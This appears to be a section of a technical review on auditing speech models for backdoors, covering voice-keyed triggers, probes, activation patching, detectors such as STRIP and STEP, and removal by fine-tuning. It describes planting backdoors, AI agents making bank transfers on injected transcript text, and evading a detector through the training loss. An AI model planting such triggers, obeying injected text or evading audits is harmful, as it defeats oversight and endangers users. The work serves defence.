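### Are simpler methods good enough?

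When researchers have labelled examples, sparse features detect little that an ordinary probe would miss. In the hallucination study, a linear classifier on Whisper-small's raw activations had an average AUC of 76%, compared with 74% for the sparse features. For Whisper large-v3, the raw activations gave 77% and the sparse features 80%. *AudioSAE* also cites work on text models in which sparse features had no advantage over linear probes on several classification tasks.

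The features were much more useful for changing the model's behaviour. When Aparin and colleagues shifted the raw activations in Whisper-small's last encoder layer along the average difference between hallucinating and normal cases, the hallucination rate fell only from 72.6% to 65.6%. Adjusting 25 features reduced it to 14.1%. This is encouraging for the audit that increases one feature at a time, because that audit depends on features having a clear effect on the output.

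Another advantage of features is that an auditor can browse them without labels, which a probe needs. But an auditor with a trusted base model can compare how far candidate sounds move the two models' activations, without training an autoencoder. Kumar did not report how well this simple comparison would have identified triggered prompts, so it is unclear how much the autoencoder added. On a speech model, the simple comparison would be worth trying first.

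## Can a backdoor keyed to one person's voice be found in the activations?

Krčo and colleagues used a particular person's voice as the trigger, which no library of clicks, horns and birdsong contains. In their main experiment, a backdoored speech recogniser transcribed other people normally but wrote "I am hacked" when the actor Judi Dench spoke, whatever she said. The attacker adds no sound to the recording, so a noise filter has nothing to remove.

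In the first phase of training, the model learned to tell many speakers apart while transcribing them. In the second, it learned to give the payload for Dench and ordinary transcripts for everyone else. For this phase, the researchers supplemented two minutes of Dench's real speech with cloned speech. They tested the model on 190 real clips from recording sessions excluded from training, so it could not succeed just by recognising one studio's acoustics.

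| Model | Payload for Dench | Payload for others | Word error rate on new data, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium | 90.2% | 1.7% | 6.7%, 13.2% |
| Parakeet | 97.0% | 0% | 9.2%, 10.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 92.4% | 3.8% | 9.9%, 26.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 77.4% | 3.8% | 5.9%, 30.9% |

The figures are averages over three training runs. Whisper-medium's results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points in its success rate. Its 1.7% false-alarm rate is consistent with four false alarms among 80 clips in one run and none in the other two.

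The last column shows results on FLEURS, a set of read sentences not used in training. The two Qwen models wrote the payload for 19.5% (7B) and 26.1% (3B) of the FLEURS recordings, none of which were of Dench. An ordinary accuracy test would therefore expose both Qwen models, but Parakeet would pass. Whisper-medium never wrote the payload on FLEURS, but its error rate doubled. That might make a buyer suspicious, although careless fine-tuning without an attack can also double the error rate.

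### How specific is the trigger?

Dench was a convenient target because the researchers had many recordings of her. With four other actors, the attack on Whisper-medium succeeded less often: 49.9% of the time for Dev Patel, 53.2% for Naomi Watts, 61.5% for Ryan Gosling and 67.7% for Michael Sheen. The average over these four rose with model size, from about 26% for Whisper-small to about 87% for Whisper-large.

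Background noise and moderate echo lowered the success rate for Dench only to 81.4% and 83.5%. Limiting the audio to telephone frequencies lowered it to 53.2%, with a standard deviation of 49 points. Three runs can differ that much only if the backdoor almost completely failed in one of them. An auditor should therefore test with full-quality recordings, even if the model will answer phones.

Other people's voices can also trigger the backdoor. For each target, Krčo and colleagues used a speaker-recognition model to find the 16 most similar voices, and tested 20 clips of each. With Watts as the target, Whisper-medium wrote the payload for 10.9% of these clips, and the false alarms came from 10 of the 16 speakers. With Sheen as the target, there were almost none. Similarity did not explain some patterns in the false alarms. When the researchers tested Whisper-large on people with Dench's accent,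 all 22 false alarms came from two speakers.

An auditor who doesn't have a recording of the target's voice might still have one of a similar voice. Whether that helps detect the backdoor seems to depend heavily on the target.

### From a transcript to a bank transfer

In another experiment, the payload was an instruction to transfer $5,000, which the speech model added to the transcript after Dench's real words. Whisper-medium did this for 93.2% of her clips and Qwen2.5-Omni 3B for 77.4%. The researchers then passed up to 32 of the altered transcripts from each training run to AI agents in a simulated bank as user requests, and checked whether the agents made the transfer.

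| Agent | Transfers, Whisper-medium transcripts | Transfers, Qwen2.5-Omni 3B transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 82.3% | 76.0% |
| Claude Sonnet | 70.8% | 70.8% |
| GPT-4o | 57.3% | 94.8% |
| Claude Haiku | 47.9% | 48.9% |

These are shares of the altered transcripts, not of all Dench's clips. With Whisper-medium and Opus, the agent would move the money for roughly 0.932 × 0.823, or 77%, of her clips. The backdoor was in the speech model, not the agents, so inspecting the agents' activations would not find it. The agents received text that looked like a request from their user, and nothing in it showed that she hadn't spoken the last sentence.

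A 50% success rate is enough for this kind of attack, since a single transfer causes the harm. Krčo and colleagues point out that an attacker might prefer a lower rate because it is harder to notice.

The most difficult payload reversed the meaning of a sentence by adding or removing a "not". Whisper-medium made the change in 35.0% of Dench's clips where it was possible, compared with 3.4% for the model without a backdoor (the automatic scoring is imperfect). Skipping the first training phase lowered the rate to 12.6%, but made little difference to the success rate for the fixed phrase.

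### Any speech model can tell speakers apart

To look for the backdoor inside Whisper-medium, the researchers compared the two-phase model with a one-phase model, which had skipped the speaker training and spent the same total number of steps learning the payload. Both had working backdoors. In this comparison they succeeded 83.5% and 84.9% of the time. (The two-phase figure is lower than the 90.2% in the main results, for what seems to be the same set-up.)

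A linear probe on the final encoder layer could tell Dench from other speakers with about 98% accuracy in both models. This is weak evidence of a backdoor, because the probe would probably do nearly as well on a Whisper model that nobody had tampered with. *Where Does Timbre Hide?* (2026) trained probes to identify the speakers in a collection of Mandarin recordings. On an ordinary small Whisper model, they were right 97.5% of the time at the best layer and 92.0% at the last, even though choosing among many speakers is harder than deciding whether a clip is of one particular person.

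*Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (Rahul, Shruthi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in Gemma-4-12B, which feeds short pieces of the waveform straight into a language model. The study used TIMIT, a set of recordings of hundreds of people reading ten sentences each. A probe at layer 6 identified the speaker correctly 99.7% of the time. Accuracy fell to 1.6% by layer 24 and to 0.4%, about chance, at the last layer, 48. Probes could still identify the speaker's gender almost perfectly at every layer.

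So speaker identity may disappear from the late layers of one clean model but remain in those of another. If an auditor could easily identify speakers from the last layer of a fine-tuned Gemma, that would be worth investigating, but the same result is normal for Whisper. Speaker-identification accuracy is therefore informative only when compared with the accuracy for the public version of the same model.

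### When identity becomes the main direction

The difference between Dench and other speakers is more prominent in the two-phase model's activations than in the one-phase model's. It accounted for 0.72 of the variance along the first principal component (the direction in which the activations vary most) in the two-phase model, but less than 0.01 in the one-phase model.

This is consistent with the probe's 98% in both. Imagine plotting every clip as a point in a long, thin cloud. If Dench's clips are slightly above everyone else's, a probe can draw a line between them, even though a clip's position along the length of the cloud is unrelated to who is speaking. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) reports a real case of this in an ordinary Whisper model. By one measure of geometric similarity, the model's activations for different speaking styles were almost identical in every layer (0.92 to 1.00,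 where 1 is a perfect match). Yet a probe could still pick the right style out of seven about 83% of the time at the last layer.

The 0.72 would be a far more useful sign if an auditor could measure it without knowing about Dench. Activation clustering, for instance, tends to find whatever dominates, which in Fortier and colleagues' models was often the speaker's gender. Unfortunately, the figure depends on how many of the clips are of the target. As in the calculation for clustering, a target who supplies a share *p* of the clips adds a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)*d*², where *d* is the distance between the two groups' averages. If the variance within each group is *s*², the share due to the target is

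*p*(1 − *p*)*d*² / (*p*(1 − *p*)*d*² + *s*²)

If half of the clips are of the target, a share of 0.72 means that *d* is about 3.2 times *s*. With the same model and the same distance, the share falls to 0.09 if the target supplies one clip in a hundred, and to 0.01 if the target supplies one in a thousand, which is as low as in the one-phase model. These values of *p* are only illustrations, but the problem is general. In a mixed collection of speech, some other difference would almost certainly become the first principal component, and Dench's clips would form a small clump off to one side.

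Even when an auditor has plenty of the target's speech, a low figure does not rule out a backdoor. The one-phase model shows almost no trace of the sign, yet its backdoor works just as often. It is somewhat less accurate, with a false positive rate of 2.5% and a word error rate of 5.4% on audiobook readings, compared with no false positives and a word error rate of 4.2% for the two-phase model. An attacker who wants a simple payload could accept that, but one who wants to reverse the meaning of sentences has more reason to use both phases and so would be more likely to leave the sign.

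A high figure doesn't prove there is a backdoor either. The model already separated Dench from other speakers in a checkpoint saved after the first phase, before it had learned any payload. That phase used only audiobook readers, so the model had not been trained to recognise her. It had become better at separating voices in general, and presumably Watts or Gosling would have stood out too.

The encoder also separates speech by features other than the speaker's identity. In the two-phase model, Dench's cloned speech formed its own cluster, apart from both her real speech and other people's. If the direction reflected only who was speaking, the real and cloned clips should have been much closer together. Some of the separation may come from recording conditions or traces of the cloning software.

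### Innocent models with the same sign

The sign does show that something has made the encoder emphasise differences between speakers. If the supplier claims only to have improved transcription, an auditor could reasonably ask for an explanation. But there are good reasons to train a speech model this way, most obviously so that it can write meeting minutes that record who said what.

*Train Short, Infer Long* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a recogniser, built with Microsoft, that transcribes speech and labels who said it. During training, a temporary decoder attached to the audio encoder learned to name the speaker of each word, and was removed at the end. Krčo and colleagues did much the same in their first phase, with a temporary classifier. Shi and colleagues used the decoder to improve speaker labelling, and on recordings of meetings it helped cut the share of words credited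 to the wrong speaker from 10.9% to 7.0%. *MOSS Transcribe Diarize Technical Report* (2026) presents another model that transcribes and attributes speech in one pass. Speaker identity might well be a dominant direction in either model's activations even if the model has no payload.

A model can also tie an output to one voice by accident. Zolkepli generated speech in 74 languages for a training set and found that, in 33 of them, the synthesiser had used practically a single voice. He warns that a model trained on such data learns how one speaker says a phrase instead of learning the phrase itself. To fix this, he added clips in three named voices per phrase for 26 of the languages. An auditor of a model trained on the original data might find a voice that makes certain phrases much more likely, even though nobody had planted a backdoor.

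To rule out such explanations, an auditor would need a control like those of Petrowitsch and colleagues. For Dench, that would be a Whisper model fine-tuned on her speech with accurate transcripts. The checkpoint saved after the first phase partly serves as this control, and it shows the same sign.

### Moving one layer between models

These results don't show whether the backdoor uses the identity direction, so the researchers copied activations from one model to the other while both processed the same recording. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) introduced this kind of patching for text models and found that copying the output of one group of attention heads from a fine-tuned model into the original was enough for the original to match the fine-tuned model's performance on a task.

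Krčo and colleagues chose 16 real clips of Dench for which the two-phase model wrote the payload and the one-phase model didn't. They ran the one-phase model on each clip but replaced the activations of a single late encoder layer with those from the two-phase model, and the payload appeared for 12 of the 16. When they instead copied one layer's activations from the one-phase model into the two-phase model, any layer from the seventh onwards removed the payload.

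The first result is more informative because it is good evidence that the late encoder layers cause the payload to appear, which neither the probe nor the principal component could show. The one-phase model's decoder had learned to write "I am hacked", but on these clips its own encoder didn't supply what the decoder needed, while the two-phase encoder did.

It is less clear that the identity direction is responsible. A patch replaces all of the layer's activations, which also encode the words, noise and recording conditions, and the later layers receive nothing else from the encoder. The reverse patch could also have worked because the two-phase decoder had not been trained on the other encoder's activations. A more precise test would change only the component along the identity direction. Patching clips of other speakers would also show whether the transplanted layer triggers the payload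 for everyone. The test used only 16 clips, chosen because the two models disagreed about them, and 12 successes are compatible with a true rate from about 50% to 90%.

For the two-phase model, the result supports starting an inspection with the encoder, as the typewriter experiments also suggested. The one-phase model seems to work differently. The probe detected Dench's identity in that model's final encoder layer, so the decoder could have learned to use this faint signal without the encoder amplifying it. If so, an auditor who examined only the encoder might find nothing unusual.

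### Searching without knowing whose voice

All of these tests used recordings of Dench. The researchers had chosen the trigger themselves, and they used the model's internals to explain how their backdoor worked. An auditor who downloads a model doesn't know whether there is a target at all. Krčo and colleagues call the auditor's kind of search representation-level auditing and list it as future work.

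No published study seems to have tried it on a speech model, so what follows is a rough design with estimated costs, not a tested method. The auditor would collect recordings of many people reading the same sentences, so that differences in wording cancel out, and play them to both the suspect model and its public version. For voice *v* and sentence *i*, let *s* and *b* be the late-layer activations of the suspect and base models, averaged over the recording. The shift is

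shift(*v*, *i*) = ‖*s*(*v*, *i*) − *b*(*v*, *i*)‖

and the score of a voice is its average shift over all the sentences, after subtracting from each shift the average for that sentence over all voices. A voice with an unusually high score, or with transcripts that differ strangely from what the person read, would get a second test with more recordings.

This would take little computing. In *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity*, Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026) built something similar to check whether audio models treat people fairly. They generated 120 sentences in 24 synthetic voices and ten styles, for a total of 28,800 clips, or about 45 hours with some repeats. A thousand voices reading 20 sentences each would make 20,000 clips, or about 30 hours of audio, which a graphics card could process much faster than real time. The average activations of all 24 of Whisper-medium's encoder layers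 would take up around half a billion numbers per model, or one gigabyte.

Twenty sentences per person is more than necessary when the payload is obvious. If a backdoor works on each of the target's clips with an independent 50% chance, five clips reveal it 97% of the time. The same 20,000 clips could then cover 4,000 people instead of 1,000, but the scores based on activations would be noisier.

Finding the right voices is much harder. There are billions of possible targets, and if the target isn't on the panel, the auditor has to hope that someone with a similar voice is. The results for similar voices suggest that this might work for a backdoor keyed to Watts but not for one keyed to Sheen. TIMIT would be convenient because all its speakers read the same two sentences, but an attacker is unlikely to target its volunteers.

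It makes more sense to start with the people worth targeting. A company that wants to let a voice agent make payments could ask the 50 employees who are allowed to approve them to read 20 sentences each. The resulting 1,000 clips, about an hour and a half of audio, would cover the targets that matter most to that company. A newspaper could do the same with its reporters. The test would still miss a backdoor that also needed a particular word, unless one of the sentences contained it.

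For public figures who won't take part, the auditor could use existing recordings, but then the sentences would differ from person to person. Cloning their voices would solve that but raise the problem of consent. *HEAR Who Said What* (2026), which cloned voices from speech collections, acknowledges that a licence to use recordings is not consent to imitate the speaker, and restricts access to the cloned audio for this reason. A clone might also fail to activate the backdoor reliably. Krčo and colleagues trained on cloned speech, so their model presumably responds to it, but another attacker might use only real recordings, an approach that worked 72.6% of the time for Dench.

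### Would the right voice stand out?

Voices affect clean models too, which could cause many false alarms. Shamsaie and Modarressi tested two commercial speech-to-speech models and found that changing only the voice altered the responses about a fifth as much as changing the sentence. One of the models answered 93.8% of questions correctly for voices with a General American accent and 88.1% for voices with a Mandarin accent. With a thousand voices, a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of them will flag ten in every clean model. Testing new recordings of the flagged voices should clear most of them, but possibly not a voice that the model handles poorly for reasons unrelated to a backdoor.

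Comparing with the public model removes some of this variation, since that model presumably has many of the same difficulties. But speaker training changes how the encoder represents everyone's voice. In the two-phase model, the representations of distinctive voices in general may have shifted far from those in the public Whisper, and Dench's might not have shifted furthest. Nobody has measured this, but the researchers already have what they need to rank a few hundred speakers, including Dench, by how far their activations shifted.

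The matching method of Haselhorst and colleagues might do better. If it worked on speech, the public model would learn to imitate the general change in how the suspect model represents voices, and the remaining differences would be specific to a few voices. Their test set is also a good model for a panel of voices. They reused the same 518 groups of ten prompts on every suspect model, so a group unrelated to one backdoor served as a control for the others. An auditor with a fixed panel could likewise discount any voice that stood out in every model and focus on those that stood out in only one.

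Collecting voices may be unnecessary. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 narrowly fine-tuned text models with their originals on random web text. The average difference in activations over the first five tokens was often enough to reveal the subject of the fine-tuning. For a model trained on false facts about baking, for example, the difference gave words such as "culinary". With a speech model, one could average the difference over ordinary recordings of any speakers and use the decoder to convert it into words. These might include "hacked", but they could not identify the voice, because the vocabulary has no entry for a particular voice, just as it has none for a click.

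The trace mostly disappeared when the researchers mixed unrelated text into the training data. Krčo and colleagues already train on a lot of ordinary speech from other people, which the model needs to behave normally for them. The data that makes a backdoor selective may therefore also hide it from this method.

### Removing a backdoor nobody has found

An owner who can't find the backdoor may still be able to remove it. Krčo and colleagues fine-tuned models with backdoors keyed to the voices of Patel and Watts on three sets of clean recordings. The table gives the share of the target's clips that still produced the payload afterward.

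| Further training | Whisper-medium, Patel | Whisper-medium, Watts | Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, Patel | Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, Watts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 66.4% | 41.8% | 50.9% |
| European Parliament speeches | 2.3% | 0% | 19.2% | 45.7% |
| Celebrity speech without the target | 0% | 0% | 2.8% | 30.2% |
| Celebrity speech including the target | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Further training removed the backdoor from Whisper almost completely in every case, even when the new data came from a very different source and did not include the target. The backdoor was much harder to remove from Qwen2.5-Omni 3B. Training on parliamentary speeches barely affected the backdoor keyed to Watts, and only recordings of Watts herself removed it, which is little use to an owner who doesn't know that she is the target. Two targets are too few to show why her backdoor lasted longer than Patel's. As in the reuse experiment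 with the typewriter model, nobody tried to make the backdoor survive further training, so the results for Whisper may be too optimistic.

Disguising the speaker's voice before the model receives it also helped at first. One method, which shifts the resonances of the voice, reduced the success rate to between 3% and 13% across the same two models and targets. When the researchers included disguised clips in the poisoned training data, the rate rose again to between 74% and 99%. Doing the same with a method that regenerates the speech in an entirely different voice brought the rate back up to between 53% and 91%. That method should leave little of the person's identity to act as a trigger, so the model may have learned to respond to the disguised voice itself. Playing it other people's disguised speech would test this.

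Clean fine-tuning might help to find the target. If it removes the backdoor and leaves most other behaviour unchanged, the original and fine-tuned versions will differ mainly in how they transcribe one person's speech. The owner could then look for the target by running both versions on recordings of the system's actual users, with their permission, and checking whose transcripts change abruptly. On the evidence so far, this has a reasonable chance of working with Whisper and a much poorer one with Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, where both versions might still write the payload.

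## Does looking inside find more than testing behaviour?

An auditor can compare two versions of a recogniser by their transcripts without seeing activations. An auditor with the weights can run the same tests and also inspect the internals, so in principle they can find at least as much. It is harder to say whether they find more in practice, because few studies have tried both approaches on the same speech models.

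The two approaches also overlap. Neural Cleanse uses the model's gradients to find a sound, but its evidence for a backdoor is behavioural, because it looks for a very small change that makes the model give nearly every recording the same label. Activation clustering gets its evidence from the model's activations.

### A comparison on spoken commands

The most direct comparison is from 2019, when Xu and colleagues tested several detectors on small LSTM models that classify ten spoken commands. Of these models, 256 were clean and 256 were backdoored with each of two attacks. The attacks used the triggers described earlier, a short burst of noise and faint noise throughout the recording. The trigger was in between 5% and 50% of the backdoored models' training recordings. The table gives each detector's AUC.

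| Method | What it reads | Short noise | Noise throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | Activations on the training data | 79.7% | 82.9% |
| Spectral signatures | Activations on the training data | 50% or less | 50% or less |
| Neural Cleanse | Gradients | 91.2% | 96.7% |
| STRIP | Outputs on the training data | 89.8% | 85.9% |
| Xu and colleagues' method, clean reference models only | Outputs | 87.5% | 85.9% |
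| Xu and colleagues' method, clean and backdoored reference models | Outputs | 99.9% | 99.8% |

The best detector reads only outputs. Among the older methods, the best and the worst both use the model's internals.

STRIP, which mixes an input with others and checks whether the model's answer changes, was designed to score single inputs, and spectral signatures were designed to score single training examples. Xu and colleagues averaged the scores over the whole training set to get one score per model, and they acknowledge that the comparison is unfair to both methods. But the averaging also gave these methods access to the poisoned recordings, which an auditor of a downloaded model would not have. Neural Cleanse did not have this access and still did better than STRIP and activation clustering on both attacks.

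Neural Cleanse did far worse on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, with AUCs of 53.7% and 57.2%. Xu and colleagues don't explain why, but it may be because their photograph classifiers were only about 61% accurate, compared with 83% for the speech models. If a tiny change can make a classifier put a photograph in almost any class, the trigger's mask is no longer unusually small. Accuracy can't be the whole explanation, though, because the handwritten digit classifiers were 98% accurate and Neural Cleanse did slightly worse on them than on speech.

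### Learning to recognise a backdoored model

Xu and colleagues' own method treats detection as a classification problem in which each example is a whole model. The auditor uses a small set of clean recordings (about 600 in the speech experiment) to train 2,048 clean reference models and 2,048 backdoored ones with randomly chosen triggers, target commands and poisoning rates. With so little data, the reference models were only 66% accurate, but that was enough for the detection method to work.

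The auditor then plays the same ten artificial inputs to every reference model *f* and joins the outputs into one list:

*R*(*f*) = [*f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂), …, *f*(*x*₁₀)]

For each of ten inputs, the model outputs ten probabilities, one per command. A small neural network learns to tell from these 100 numbers whether the model has a backdoor. Training uses gradients to adjust the inputs together with the network, so that clean and backdoored models differ most on those inputs. To check a new model, the auditor only has to play it the ten inputs and read the probabilities.

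Learning a backdoor apparently also changes a small model's probabilities on strange inputs that don't contain the trigger, so the auditor doesn't have to find the trigger to detect the backdoor. An accuracy test would miss this change because it uses ordinary recordings and checks only the top answer.

However, the 99.9% is for triggers of the same general kind as those in the reference models, although Xu and colleagues excluded exact duplicates. On images, the method also detected triggers with new shapes, with AUCs from 89% to nearly 100%. Xu and colleagues could not repeat their tests of unfamiliar attacks with speech models, because the attacks rarely worked on those models. The speech result therefore doesn't show whether the method can detect backdoors that respond to speed, emotion or a person's voice.

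An attacker who knows the detector can evade it by adding its score to the training loss:

*L* = *L*_train + *λ*·*L*_detector

This always worked and barely affected the model's accuracy. To counter this, Xu and colleagues gave the detector's network random weights that the attacker doesn't know and adjusted only the ten inputs. On speech, this version had AUCs of 96.6% and 91.9% against ordinary backdoors, and 88.9% and 90.5% against attackers who had trained their models to fool a random detector of their own.

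Training the reference models takes the most time. On handwritten digits, each took about 12 seconds to train, so the preparation took around 14 hours on one graphics card. Checking a model then took less than three milliseconds. Neural Cleanse needed no preparation but took 57 seconds per model. The learned detector therefore saves time only if someone checks more than about 860 models that do the same task.

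### Could the same method check Whisper?

Training thousands of copies of Whisper from scratch is infeasible, but an auditor could fine-tune the public version instead. If each run took an hour on one graphics card, 4,096 runs would take 171 days, or 11 days on 16 cards. That is expensive but possible for a large company. Fewer models might be enough, since 256 gave good results on the digits.

The outputs are a bigger obstacle, because a command classifier gives ten probabilities per input, while Whisper gives about 50,000 for each token, and these depend on the tokens before it. Adjusting the test inputs would also require repeatedly computing gradients through thousands of large models.

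The reference models would also have to cover a much wider range of attacks. The payload could be any sentence, and the trigger could be anything from a click to a particular person's voice. A detector trained on one kind of backdoor might miss another kind that leaves different signs. For a speech language model, the auditor would have to choose written instructions as well as sounds, and a backdoor that affects only emotion recognition might leave no trace when the model is told to transcribe.

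Comparing outputs with a single trusted model takes much less compute and may work almost as well. In the text experiments by Petrowitsch and colleagues, all four backdoors in the table showed up more clearly in outputs than in activations. Nobody seems to have published the same comparison for speech.

### Checking recordings one at a time

STRIP is the best-known behavioural test for single inputs. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) introduced it for images, and *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method on Deep Neural Networks* (Gao, Kim and colleagues, 2019) extended it to text and audio. In the audio version, the detector lays 100 other recordings over the suspicious one, one at a time, and runs the model on each mixture. A clean recording of "seven" should become harder to recognise when somebody says "two" over it. If the recording contains a trigger, the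 trigger remains in every mixture, so the model keeps giving the attacker's label.

The detector measures this by the average entropy of the outputs:

*H* = −(1/*N*) Σₙ Σᵢ *y*ₙᵢ log₂ *y*ₙᵢ

Here *y*ₙᵢ is the probability of label *i* for mixture *n*, and *N* is the number of mixtures. Low entropy is the warning sign. Entropy is 0 when the model gives all the probability to one label for every mixture, and 1 when it always splits the probability evenly between two digits.

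Gao, Kim and colleagues tested STRIP on two classifiers of ten spoken digits, with random noise as the trigger. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 3% of clean recordings, STRIP missed 3.55% of triggered recordings for one network and 5.45% for the other, excluding those that failed to activate the backdoor. The threshold for the first network was only 0.066, so the network's confidence had to be above 99% on average before STRIP flagged a recording.

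*SpeechGuard* improves the mixing step. If the added recording always has the same volume, it can drown out a quiet speaker and barely affect a loud one. *SpeechGuard* instead scales it to be 10 decibels quieter than the recording under test. On Speech Commands, with 1% of clean recordings wrongly flagged, the method missed at most 1.5% of triggered recordings for a convolutional network. For an LSTM with attention, it missed 2.9% when the trigger was random noise, 10.0% when it was a tone and 16.1% when it was an environmental sound. (The paper calls the tone ultrasonic, but its frequency is 6 kHz, which people can hear.)

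*SpeechGuard* also tries to remove the trigger from flagged recordings by masking parts of the spectrogram. This cut the attack success rate to below 10% in every test. It worked best for tones, which occupy few frequencies. When the trigger was random noise, the mask also removed much of the speech, and accuracy on masked clean recordings fell from 96.9% to 60.4% in the worst case.

### Triggers that are too stable or too fragile

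STRIP relies on the trigger surviving mixing. A beep usually does, but an angry voice may not if the added speaker is calm, and a room's echo may not if the added speech was recorded elsewhere. *STEP* (Wang et al., March 2026) therefore looks for two opposite signs.

The first sign, which STRIP also uses, is a label that stays the same when it should change. STEP mixes the recording with other speech at three levels, using five different recordings at each level, and counts how often the label changes. The second sign is a label that changes when it should stay the same. To test for this, STEP applies 11 mild distortions, such as background noise, added echo, a low-pass filter or a small change of speed. People would still understand the words or recognise the speaker, and the model should too. But a distortion can break a delicate trigger, and then the model goes back to the correct label.

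STEP runs the model 26 extra times per recording and uses only the labels, not probabilities. For each of the two signs, a simple anomaly detector learns from clean recordings how often labels normally change. STEP then combines the two scores, giving more weight to the one that varies less on clean recordings.

Wang and colleagues ran the main test on a model that identifies 251 speakers from LibriSpeech. The table compares STEP's AUC with STRIP's for seven triggers.

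| Trigger | STRIP | STEP |
|---|---|---|
| Steady tone | 99.97% | 99.97% |
| Ultrasonic tone | 99.97% | 100% |
| Environmental sound | 100% | 99.85% |
| Raised pitch with a hidden signal | 91.6% | 97.3% |
| Musical effect on the whole recording | 88.4% | 95.0% |
| Emotional voice | 76.6% | 97.7% |
| Room echo | 76.2% | 95.7% |
| Average | 90.4% | 97.9% |

STEP had almost no room to improve on other methods for added sounds. Its advantage comes from triggers that change the whole recording, which a search for a fixed sound can't reconstruct. Both parts of the method are necessary. With the mixing test alone, the AUC was 56.6% for emotion and 58.1% for room echo. With the distortions alone, it was about 94% for both, but fell to 89.5% for the steady tone.

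STEP's average equal error rate was 4.54%, which is the share of triggered recordings it missed, and of clean ones it wrongly flagged, when the threshold was set to make those shares equal. On speech-command models, the average AUC was 97.5% with the same type of network. With two other types, it was about 92%, and the equal error rate rose to between 10% and 12%. STEP also caught every successful attack among 180 recordings that the researchers had played through a loudspeaker and re-recorded on phones.

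Wang and colleagues compared STEP with four methods that, like STEP, use only a model's outputs. They list six detectors that need the model's internals but did not run any of them, so none of this shows that testing behaviour works better than looking inside.

The other three competitors mostly failed. One of them, SCALE-UP, changes a recording's volume and checks whether the label stays the same. It did no better than guessing, because the models first rescale every recording to a common level, which cancels the change. On another speaker model without this step, SCALE-UP's AUC was above 98%. Rescaling was one of the possible reasons given earlier for the failure of Lin and colleagues' volume trigger, and this result shows that it can stop volume from affecting a speech model's output.

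### A detector that has to wait for the attacker

Because STRIP and STEP judge single recordings, neither can clear a model before deployment, when the attacker hasn't yet used the trigger.

An auditor who plays a library of sounds to the model would gain little by running STEP on each one. The auditor's clean recordings have known labels, so if adding a car horn makes the model answer "left" every time, the auditor can detect the backdoor from the wrong answers alone. STEP is more useful in live operation, where nobody knows the correct answer.

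When triggers are rare, false alarms are the main problem. Suppose a voice assistant receives 10,000 recordings a day and one of them contains a trigger. At an error rate of 4.54%, STEP would probably catch that recording but would also flag about 450 clean ones. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more attacks.

Transcription is harder still. Wang and colleagues did not test transcription, but they suggest measuring how much the transcript changes instead of whether a label changes. That should work for a payload that replaces the whole transcript. For *GhostWord*, Nafez and colleagues adapted STRIP to single words, but it could not distinguish triggered words from clean ones. Their trigger has less than a hundredth of the energy of the speech under it, so mixing in another speaker may drown it out.

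For cruder attacks on speech recognisers, even STRIP may be unnecessary. Nafez and colleagues reproduced two earlier attacks and found that simple preprocessing, such as removing sections without speech, could stop them. Removing these sections requires neither access to activations nor repeated runs of the model.

### A benchmark with both kinds of detector

*BackdoorMBTI* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is a public benchmark that runs both activation clustering and STRIP on audio. The researchers planted four kinds of backdoor in a small convolutional classifier of spoken commands, poisoning 10% of the recordings. They repeated each test once with noise added to a quarter of the data and once with a quarter of the labels wrong, for 12 tests in all.

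Activation clustering found about 32% of the poisoned recordings in every test, with an F1 score between 14% and 15%. For one attack, the recall *R* was 32.0% and the F1 score *F* was 14.6%, which gives the precision:

*P* = *F*·*R* / (2*R* − *F*) ≈ 9.4%

Fewer than one in ten of the flagged recordings contained the trigger, about the same share as in the whole dataset, so the method did about as well as flagging recordings at random.

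In ten of the 12 tests, STRIP's F1 scores were between 14% and 17%, no better than the roughly 17% expected from flagging half of the recordings at random. In the other two tests, which used an ultrasonic trigger with noisy data or wrong labels, it scored 72% and 76%. Yu and colleagues conclude that noise helps defences. But it is hard to see why wrong labels would help this much with one trigger and not with the other three, so the choice of threshold may be a better explanation.

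Activation clustering also scored below 16% on every image and text attack in the benchmark, including a simple patch on photographs, although Chen and colleagues had detected patches on digits and traffic signs almost perfectly. This suggests a problem with the implementation or the settings, so the results don't show that the method is unsuited to speech. The speech test may also have been impossible to pass, as in Thebaud and colleagues' experiment, because the poisoned recordings were not a minority of their class. If the attacker relabels 10% of all recordings as one of 35 commands, the relabelled recordings make up roughly three-quarters of that command's class.

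There are no audio results for Neural Cleanse in the benchmark, because the benchmark's version of the method accepts only fixed-size inputs and would need modification. This can't be a fundamental obstacle, since Xu and colleagues had already run Neural Cleanse on spoken commands.

STRIP's results on Speech Commands range from nearly perfect in *SpeechGuard* to no better than chance in *BackdoorMBTI*. Both papers use the same basic idea and the same dataset, so details such as the volume of the mixture seem to matter more than whether a detector looks inside the model. Huang and colleagues also report that their voice-changing attack resists both approaches, withstanding STRIP and, to some degree, spectral signatures.

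### Which method for which job?

The methods are used to answer different questions, so a higher AUC doesn't mean one can replace another. The times in the table are for small classifiers of handwritten digits.

| Method | Question | What it needs | Cost | Triggers it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | Is the training set poisoned? | Training data and activations | 27 seconds per model | Any that change activations more than gender or other ordinary differences do |
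| Neural Cleanse | Is the model backdoored? | Weights and clean recordings | 57 seconds per model | Fixed added sounds |
| Xu and colleagues' detector | Is the model backdoored? | Output probabilities and clean recordings | 14 hours once, then milliseconds per model | Those similar to the triggers in its reference models |
| STRIP | Is this recording triggered? | Output probabilities and clean recordings | 10 to 100 runs per recording | Added sounds that survive mixing |
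| STEP | Is this recording triggered? | Output labels and clean recordings | 26 runs per recording | Added sounds and changes to the whole recording |

Neural Cleanse is a sensible first check for a buyer who has downloaded a speech-command classifier, and it uses the model's internals. No method in the table has a published result on telling whether a speech recogniser or a speech language model is backdoored.

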